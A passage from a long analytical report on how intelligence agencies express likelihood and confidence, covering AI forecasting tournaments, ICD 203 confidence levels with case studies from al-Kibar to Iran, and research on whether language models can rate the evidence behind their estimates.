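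Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that the superforecasters forecast in a single round in 2024, and that the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but agrees that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions favour systems with fast access to data, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually match the humans by luck.

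Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair objections. Early rankings have also been unstable. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three fell below them by April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

A more important problem for intelligence work is that forecasters can see the market's current price on market questions, so they can do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line*, a forum post (Dominus, 2026), checked whether anyone had improved on that price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching the market is still an achievement, but an analyst writing about a secret weapons programme has no market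 price to start from.

### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professionals and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains how it compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. If an event happens, the bot team's score is:

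100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column shows what that average would mean for a single event that happened after the professionals had given it a 70% chance.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
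|---|---|---|
| third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| first quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| spring 2026 | −1.3 | 69% |
| summer 2026 | −0.3 | 70% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. They still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus competition, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

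Accuracy depends heavily on the system. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1, far below the team of the best ten. In spring, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt but varied the underlying model and sometimes the search tool. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score relative to the other bots (11.3), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.9), GPT-5.2 (8.6) and o3 (8.5), but the margins were too small to establish an order. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the bot that reasoned more scored better. The best of these simple bots finished only 18th of 173 in the full tournament, behind systems built specifically for forecasting.

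In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. These systems also work differently from a drafting assistant. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to assess their reasoning. An agency can't assume that "likely" in a chatbot's draft is as accurate as a probability from such a system, even if both use the same model.

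### Models, analysts and secret questions

The ForecastBench scores do not show whether AI systems forecast better than the Canadian analysts, because the analysts answered different questions and their Brier score of 0.074 is not adjusted for difficulty.

The leaderboards also rank systems by a single score, so they leave out calibration, which the Canadian audit measured separately. Language models are often badly overconfident on trivia, but the best forecasting systems may not be. An agency would need a system's individual forecasts to find out how often events labelled "likely" happen.

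Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether an event will happen. Intelligence assessments are often about what will happen if something else does, for example whether a ceasefire will survive if local commanders stop obeying the capital. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. He also notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A system with good overall scores may therefore still make large errors on a particular subject, especially one that is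 changing fast.

The closest public evidence on intelligence-style questions comes from ForecastBench, which uses conflict data from ACLED and questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These cover some of the same subjects as intelligence assessments, but the evidence is public and the outcomes are clear enough to score. An intelligence analyst may have three secret reports, one of them planted by an adversary, and may never learn the outcome. None of these benchmarks tests a model under those conditions, and no agency appears to have published a model's record on classified questions. An agency could start such a record by entering a model alongside its own analysts in a classified prediction market like the one Stastny and Lehner studied.

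## What a confidence level measures and how it has failed

A forecasting record shows how good an agency's probabilities have been on average. An official reading a single assessment also needs to know how far to trust the "likely" in it, and US agencies try to convey this with a confidence level.

A confidence level is meant to add information about the grounds for a probability. For example, a laboratory has tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair. Nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be weighted to land heads always, never, or at any rate in between. The next toss of either coin has a 50% chance of heads, but for the untested coin that figure reflects only the lack of any reason to favour one side.

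The grounds for a probability make no difference to a single bet. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, explain this with two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. A player who can't tell them apart has a 60% chance of drawing red, and should bet as if there were one urn known to hold 60% red marbles. Most people prefer known odds, which leads to a contradiction. Someone who prefers an urn known to be half red and half black to an urn of unknown mix, whichever colour wins the prize, is treating red and black as each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, although the two chances must add up to 100%.

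The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose every possible weighting of the untested coin is equally likely at the start, and each coin then lands heads in eight of its next ten tosses. The chance of heads on the following toss stays at about 50% for the tested coin but rises to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, for the untested one.

### "Almost certainly" with low confidence

A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) later released, argues that some likelihood terms cannot go with some confidence levels, though every pairing should be possible if likelihood and confidence are separate. The paper accepts the statement that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence. But it calls it nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then report low confidence.

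For an invasion, the arithmetic supports the paper. Suppose the chance of an invasion tomorrow is 99% if the analyst's evidence is sound and 1% if it is worthless, since countries rarely invade on any given day. If r is the chance that the evidence is sound, then:

probability of invasion = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r)

For the chance of invasion to reach 95%, the bottom of the US band for "almost certain", r has to be about 96%. An analyst who is that sure of the evidence should not report low confidence in it. If r is only 50%, the chance of invasion is also 50%, and the right term is "roughly even chance".

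The result changes if the judgment is that Sylvania almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow. An analyst with no sources in Sylvania can still put this at 99% from the base rate alone. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a medical example in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. A doctor can tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because hardly anyone has it. The doctor could also say so after many tests, and would then have evidence about this patient. "Almost certainly" with low confidence can therefore coherently describe a judgment that rests only on a strong base rate.

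"Low" may not be the right level for such a judgment, because ODNI's directive lets analysts base confidence on more than sources. One analyst could choose "high", arguing that a base rate drawn from thousands of cases is excellent evidence, while another could choose "low" by counting only reports about Sylvania. They would agree on the probability and on every fact, and the directive would not show which of them was wrong.

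President George W. Bush received a similar pairing in 2007, when the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed him on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir that analysts were virtually certain the reactor was a military facility. But they could find no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel and no work on a weapon, so Hayden reported a weapons programme with only low confidence. Bush replied that a pre-emptive strike required an imminent threat, which was hard to claim with low confidence. He decided not to attack, and Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

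When US officials made the case public in April 2008, they again called the weapons purpose a "low-confidence" judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The two statements are compatible because officials had reasoned largely by elimination. The site had no power lines to carry electricity, and Syria had better facilities for research. But anyone who took "low confidence" to mean "probably not" would have concluded almost the opposite of what Hayden believed.

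### Three levels without a definition

The word "confidence" had several uses in intelligence before it became a required rating. According to the university paper, analysts in the 1950s and 1960s used it mainly for margins of error in estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures. Kent's 1964 essay on likelihood terms did not discuss it. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that in the 1970s Samuel Wilson, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wanted to know why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976 the agency tried using a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but soon dropped the scheme. In 1984 an interagency committee on weapons produced a "Confidence Level Table" that, despite its name, matched likelihood terms to ranges of probability.

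Explicit confidence levels became more common shortly before the Iraq war, but they were still undefined. The 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, the analysts might have meant that this was 90% likely. They might instead have thought it about 60% likely and meant that most of them agreed it was probably true.

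ICD 203 made confidence levels compulsory in 2007 but did not define them. Most agencies adopted the three levels used by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving the analyst. Two agencies could therefore give the same judgment different levels without disagreeing about the evidence.

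Without a shared definition, there is also no rule for combining ratings. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) considers an organisation that receives two warnings of the same cyberattack, each with middle confidence. The ratings would be the same whether both senders first feared a serious attack and then decided it didn't look too bad, or both expected nothing and then began to worry. In the first case the organisation can relax a little, but in the second, two warnings are more alarming than one.

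Some estimates used confidence in place of likelihood. The 2007 estimate on Iran stated "with high confidence" that the country would not be able to make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton objects that "will not" implies certainty about the future, so readers can't tell what probability the confidence applies to. Wheaton considers whether "confidence" might mean how sure the analysts felt, how likely the event was, or how wide the margin of error was, and finds that none of these fits the estimate's use of the word. A margin of error, for example, needs a figure to apply to.

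Senior officials complained about the confusion, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to state probability and confidence in separate sentences. His instruction covered the council's products and material for the President's Daily Brief, and ICD 203 extended it to the whole intelligence community in 2015. Cardillo described confidence as conviction in a judgment, reflecting mainly trust in the sources. That definition combines a feeling with a property of the evidence, and one can be high when the other is low, as happened with Hayden.

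The new rule kept the two statements apart on the page but did not settle what confidence means. Agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in late 2018. Some years earlier, an analyst had complained on an internal forum that they were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". According to the university paper, most products now appear to default to "moderate". The paper gives no figures, but if this is right, the confidence level seldom helps a reader tell a well-founded judgment from a weak one.

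### What confidence could usefully convey

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single rating with three separate pieces of information.

Reliability of the evidence is the extent to which a judgment rests on knowledge of the particular case rather than the analyst's prior assumptions. A judgment about a coin's odds rests on more reliable evidence if the coin has been tested. Many agencies count sources, but the count is only a rough guide to reliability because one decisive source can be enough.

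The range of reasonable opinion is how far apart informed people's probability estimates could be. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists, for example, run detailed simulations but reach different answers because they use different models.

Responsiveness is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change as new information arrives. Unlike the other two, it depends on time and resources. Nobody has reliable evidence on whether two great powers will be at war in ten years, but another month of study is unlikely to change the estimate much.

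Responsiveness bears most directly on whether to act now or wait. The convoy example shows how, using probabilities from two scenarios that Friedman and Zeckhauser invented for another purpose. If there is a 70% chance that rebels will close the mountain road, the $70,000 detour costs as much on average as risking a $100,000 loss.

- Analysts have exhausted their sources. More study is equally likely to leave the estimate at 60%, 70% or 80%. An official who waits will take the mountain road at 60%, with an expected loss of $60,000, and otherwise face an expected cost of $70,000. The average is about $66,700, so waiting is worth about $3,300.
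- A drone flight is due tomorrow. There is a 35% chance of learning that the rebels will close the road, a 15% chance of learning that they won't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The official pays nothing extra if the road will stay open and otherwise faces a cost of $70,000. The average is $59,500, so waiting is worth $10,500.

An agency could easily label both estimates "likely" with low confidence, yet waiting is worth three times as much when the drone is due. A reader can also check the analyst's numbers, because the possible future estimates must average to the current one, which is 70% in both scenarios. If the analyst expects the estimate to rise, they should raise it now.

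Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions. In 2016 they surveyed 223 national security professionals, mostly mid-career US military officers, at the National War College in Washington. Each read three short scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probabilities by 15 percentage points. For example, some participants read that there was a 60% chance the hostages were in the compound, and others read 75%. The researchers also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their view.

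Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on whether participants supported the operation, and reliability narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether participants wanted to gather more information first. The table shows average support for gathering more information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Analysts disagree significantly | Analysts disagree little |
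|---|---|---|
| Estimate could change with more study | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made no detectable difference to whether participants wanted to wait when more study could help, but when it probably couldn't, participants still wanted to wait if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, though it is hard to see what waiting would achieve if nobody expects to learn anything. Participants also read the three facts in plain sentences, so the experiment does not show that an official could infer any of them from the word "moderate".

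In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each on all three dimensions, using five-point scales. They gave the same rating on all three only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed by at least three points in a quarter of cases. A single confidence level would have hidden those differences.

### The bin Laden compound

In spring 2011 Barack Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser collected, the head of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most others put it at about 80%, and a few at 30% or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion".

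The numbers were estimates of likelihood, but participants and later accounts called them levels of confidence. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, spoke of percentages of confidence. The spread between the figures did reflect confidence in another sense, the range of reasonable opinion. Morell explained that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that the differences came from experience. The counterterrorism staff had had a run of recent successes, while Morell remembered the Iraq estimate.

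Obama reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50–50. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this gave too much weight to the low figures, at least one of which came from a team instructed to be sceptical. The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, rather than estimating a probability.

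Either way, responsiveness changed before the raid. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find other ways of learning who lived there. By spring they had tried the feasible ones without a conclusive answer, and each week of delay increased the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. A rating of "moderate confidence" in both seasons would not have shown this change in responsiveness, which mattered most to the decision.

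### High and moderate confidence on Russia

In January 2017, US agencies published an assessment of Russia's interference in the presidential election. They judged that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) made the cause of the split public. An early draft grouped three Russian aims together: to undermine faith in American democracy, to damage Hillary Clinton, and to help Trump. Several good sources supported the first two, and everyone at the drafting meeting accepted "high confidence" for them. The claim about helping Trump relied mainly on one highly classified CIA report, including a clause of which a senior officer said "five people read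 it five ways". NSA and some others objected, so the drafters separated that claim and NSA settled on "moderate" confidence.

The review agreed with NSA. An annex to the assessment explained that high confidence generally indicates good information from multiple sources, but the assessment emphasised only one. It also argued that hurting one candidate in a two-person race helps the other. The review calls this argument plausible and sensible, but an inference. ICD 203 counts logic as a basis for confidence too, so the CIA and FBI could have cited the argument, though they would still have had to explain why their own annex did not apply. The assessment omitted credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

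The disagreement thus concerned one step on a three-step scale, for one judgment that all three agencies shared. The public argument was much broader. On 9 December 2016, before the drafting began, newspapers had already reported a "high confidence" conclusion about helping Trump. The 2025 review found that one "high" should have been "moderate", but it called the assessment as a whole "defensible" and praised much of its rigour. When the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, released the review, he did not mention these favourable findings, and wrote that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence", as The Japan Times reported. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* quoted the same review in the assessment's defence. Neither side made much use of the narrow finding about the confidence level.

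### Low confidence on COVID-19 and on Iran

In January 2025 the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. The agency had declined for years to choose between the two, until its outgoing director, William Burns, asked for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. CBS News reported that the agency had no new intelligence and that its statement said both origins remained plausible. According to Fortune (2025), the rating meant that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory.

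The CIA's sentence appears to break the rule against combining confidence and likelihood. It is also vague about likelihood. If the two origins it compares are the only possible ones, "more likely" covers everything from 51% to 99%, and readers had only "low confidence" to help them guess the figure. A cautious reader might have inferred one just above 50%. The Daily Mail instead announced in its headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, judged a misrepresentation.

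Five months later the same label had the opposite effect. After US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, someone leaked a DIA report estimating that the attack had set the programme back by only a few months. DIA called it a "preliminary, low confidence assessment" in a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Hegseth slams media over leaked Iran damage assessment*. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025), the analysts had used information from the first day and a half after the strikes, and the report noted that they would keep refining it.

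Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the low confidence as a reason to dismiss the finding, and told reporters that the damage was "far more likely severe, and obliterated", as OPB (2025) reported. But low confidence in an estimate of a few months is a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes, from almost no setback to a setback of years, and is not evidence for the most favourable one. President Trump had declared the sites "obliterated" within hours of the attack, as Just Security noted, when there was even less information. Hegseth also cited CIA, Israeli and international reports of severe damage, according to another article in Just Security, and those could have been good grounds for disagreeing with DIA.

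The COVID-19 and Iran judgments were both rated "low confidence", but the chances of getting a better estimate were very different. Intelligence officials thought the origin of the pandemic might never be resolved, because China would not cooperate, so there was little point in waiting. In Iran, more evidence about the damage was likely within weeks. An official deciding whether to wait would have needed to know how likely better evidence was, and the rating did not include that information.

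### Reinforce, refine, replace or do nothing

The university paper sets out four options: reinforce confidence levels with better guidance, refine the concept, replace it, or do nothing. Reinforcement would mean agreeing on criteria across the agencies and testing them before adoption, with a real possibility of rejecting them. According to the paper, reinforcement would probably not be enough, because it assumes that the underlying concept is sound.

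The public cases support that doubt. The Russia assessment included written criteria, yet two agencies chose a level that did not fit them. On COVID-19 and Iran, "low" was probably correct under any agency's criteria, but it helped readers little. Better definitions might make ratings more consistent, but readers still could not tell from one word whether a gap in the evidence was permanent or temporary.

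Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme could refine the existing confidence levels or replace them. It would be harder for analysts, who would have to predict their own changes of mind, and neither experiment tested whether they can do this accurately. But the statements could be short. For Iran, DIA could have written: "This estimate relies on information from the first day and a half. We expect it could change substantially within weeks." For COVID-19, the CIA could have written: "Reasonable analysts disagree about this judgment. Without Chinese cooperation, we do not expect further study to settle it."

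In ICD 203 itself, the choice so far has in effect been to do nothing: its rules on confidence have not changed since 2015.

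## What a confidence level could mean for a language model

ICD 203 requires a confidence level from analysts, so an agency that has a model draft its judgments will presumably want one from the model too. The easiest way to get one is to ask. A model that puts the chance of rebels closing the mountain road at 70% will also write "high", "moderate" or "low" on request. For that word to tell an official what a confidence level should, four claims have to hold:

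1. Confidence describes the evidence behind a judgment.
2. A model can identify the evidence it used.
3. It can rate that evidence.
4. Its rating predicts how far the judgment would move if the evidence changed.

Human analysts often fall short here too, but an agency can test a model much more directly. It can remove a report from the model's input and run the model again, while an analyst would still remember the report.

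### "Confidence" as the chance of being right

ICD 203 defines confidence as a description of the evidence. In machine learning, "confidence" usually means the probability that an answer is correct, and the calibration studies use it that way. For a forecast, that probability is the same as the likelihood of the event. If a model answers "the rebels will close the road", the probability that the answer is correct is the probability that they close it. An official who reads "likely, with 70% confidence" has therefore received the likelihood twice. ICD 203 keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences to prevent this kind of confusion.

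Even a good calibration record does not show which of a model's forecasts rested on strong evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of a hundred events on strong evidence and to each of another hundred on weak evidence, and 70 events in each set happen. The model is perfectly calibrated on both sets, despite the difference in evidence.

Bayesian statistics makes a distinction that is closer to the intelligence meaning of confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* explains that Bayesian methods separate randomness or ambiguity that nobody can remove from uncertainty that comes from the model's own limits. Almost all the uncertainty about the laboratory's well-tested coin is of the first kind. The university paper that ODNI released lists AI's ability to calculate uncertainty among the reasons to rethink confidence levels, but such calculations help only if they measure the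 state of the evidence.

### Can a model identify and rate its evidence?

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify what influenced their answers. They gave a model a trivia question along with a user's suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it. The model also had to state what it had relied on.

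Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on this test, where guessing scores 0.50. When a suggestion had changed their answer, nine of them credited it only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference. Training on the results of such removal tests raised the scores of four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90, so developers can teach much of this skill.

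An agency can test which reports an estimate depends on, without relying on the model's own account, by removing each report in turn and seeing whether the estimate changes. Reading the citations doesn't show this. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce the same text from a document or from memory.

The results on rating evidence are more encouraging. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses problems with an exact right answer. Two sources each send three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are correlated. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, and the resulting probability for a reader who started at 50%.

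| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. The researchers then told them to count each source only once, a common safeguard against double counting. Both models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction works when reports copy one another, but it discards evidence when they are independent. Strong models can therefore weigh reports well if someone tells them how the reports are related, but in intelligence work often nobody knows this.

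Models can also give too much weight to a source's description of itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighed evidence differently depending on where it was said to come from, even when nothing authenticated that claim. It also found that models adopted a source's errors more often when they already found the wrong answer plausible. An adversary who plants a report would try to exploit both tendencies.

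There is less evidence on whether a rating predicts how far a judgment would move. The closest study, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), asked Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, which of several documents would change its decision most if removed. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions. None of these studies checks whether a model's estimates move further after it writes "low confidence" than after it writes "high confidence", which is the result an agency would most want.

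### Asking again, and asking differently

Many systems treat agreement among a model's repeated answers as a sign of reliability. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

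GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones get more of these questions right. But agreement among samples can mislead with any model, because the samples all come from the same system and can all repeat a misconception it learned in training. Fifty samples are therefore closer to one analyst's repeated answers than to the answers of fifty analysts.

Rewording the question is a harder test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four versions correctly on all four tries in 85.8% of the groups.

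The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter test. If its errors had fallen independently across the 16 tries, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶), so its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Repeating those questions more times would not have produced a right answer to cast doubt on the wrong ones. Rewording them often would have produced one, because most groups with any failure had only one version that caused trouble. But most of the wrong answers involved images, so the size of the gap may differ for written reports.

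Ding found a similar weakness in GPT-4.1's answers to multiple-choice questions. The model's most common answer had the same content in every ordering of the options on only 56% of 48 questions, so some of its apparent certainty came from the position of an option in the list.

Both tests can reveal that a model interprets its evidence inconsistently, but they can't detect evidence that is weak yet easy to interpret. If the only report on the road comes from a driver who is guessing, a good model may give 70% every time, whatever the wording. Answers can become more stable without any new evidence, as they did when Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain their readings of likelihood terms. The explanations also moved different models' answers further apart.

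### Agreement between different models

Asking models from several developers may not correct for one model's habits, because the others can share them. In one of Kelly's groups of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models learn from much of the same public text, and their developers train them in similar ways.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, their worth in independent votes is:

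n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates their shared bias, because if two forecasters sensibly give 70% to an event that then doesn't happen, their errors match even though neither reasoned badly. Spiro also used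 older models without web search. But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were still tightly clustered, even with a research step. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from the others, so including them improved a combined forecast more than Grok 4's own accuracy would suggest.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates:

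shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At 0.36, 4.2% of false claims would get past both models, and at 0.26, 3.3% would. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

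An official learns more when models disagree than when they agree. If two good models read the same file and give probabilities of 40% and 80%, the official can see some of the range of reasonable opinion. If both give 70%, they could still both be wrong, because they may share a mistake or may have correctly read the same bad report.

### Asking for a range

A single probability cannot show whether a model has good reasons for 50% or no idea. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, therefore ask for a range. The method has four steps:

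1. The model receives or generates a list of possible answers.
2. For each answer, it writes the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible.
3. Software checks that the lower figures add up to no more than 100%, and asks again if they do not.
4. The software subtracts the sum of the lower figures from 100% to get a score for how imprecise the model's view is.

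Suppose the model gives a 65–75% chance that the rebels close the road and a 25–35% chance that it stays open. The score is 100 − (65 + 25), or 10 points. Ranges of 40–90% and 10–60% give a score of 50 points, although the model's best estimate for closure could be 70% in both cases.

A separate prompt has the model give single probabilities as bets. For each possible answer, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if that answer is right, and its prices must add up to $1. More even prices indicate greater uncertainty about the answer.

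Yang and colleagues tested whether the two prompts measure different things by having GPT-5 mini infer a rule for scrambling words from examples. They could make the task uncertain by randomly putting some letters in lower case, which created ambiguity that no number of examples could remove, or by giving fewer examples, which left the model with less evidence about the rule. More random lower case raised the uncertainty in the bets but hardly changed the ranges. More examples narrowed the ranges roughly in line with the model's errors but did not improve its ordinary stated confidence.

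This is the best evidence here that a model can report how much it knows separately from how likely something is. But every example in the task was relevant and came from the same reliable process, so the experiment does not show that the model would widen its range when its only source is unreliable.

The researchers also tested ordinary questions, using 200 from each collection. The table gives each measure's discrimination score (0.5 is chance).

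| Questions | GPT-5: stated confidence | GPT-5: range | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stated confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| MAQA, unambiguous | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The ranges helped Gemini and made almost no difference to GPT-5. This test checks confidence in the machine-learning sense of whether the answer is right, not the quality of the evidence.

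A range could also confuse readers if an agency prints it beside a likelihood term. In "likely (55–80%)", the figures define the word. A model's range of 40–90% describes the uncertainty in its probability estimate. An assessment that gives both has to explain which is which.

### Two ways to reach 70%

Suppose a model reads one of two files about the mountain road. The first contains one report from a driver who puts the chance of closure at 70% and whose access nobody has confirmed. The second contains five reports from drivers in different villages, who all say 70%. The model gives 70% in both cases.

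Now a new report of ordinary quality arrives and puts the chance at 30%. As a simplification, suppose the model averages the reports, counting the unconfirmed driver as half an ordinary report. If the old evidence is worth n ordinary reports, the new estimate is:

(n × 70% + 30%) / (n + 1)

The estimate drops to 43% with the first file, where n is 0.5, but only to 63% with the second, where n is 5. The evidence behind the two estimates differs greatly, but most of the usual measures would not show this difference.

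| Measure | One weak report | Five independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| stated probability | 70% | 70% |
| agreement across samples | probably high | probably high |
| stability under rewording | probably high | probably high |
| agreement between models | probably high | probably high |
| probability range | wide, if the model recognises the weakness | narrower |
| separate origins | 1 | 5 |
| estimate after the contrary report | 43% | 63% |

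Someone has to trace where the reports came from as well as count them. If the five drivers had all heard much of their news from the same shopkeeper, the correlation between their errors might be 0.5. Their five reports would then count as about 1.7 independent ones under Kohli's formula, which also works for people, and the contrary report would lower the estimate to 55%.

Software can help to check whether each source supports the judgment. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) describes a method that compares each sentence of an answer with its source and treats the result as up to ten observations for or against the sentence. A source that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence adds no observations, so the uncertainty rises but the probability does not change. A confidence level should behave in roughly this way, though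 the method cannot detect deception in the source.

An agency could put the useful measures into the label. For the first file, it might read:

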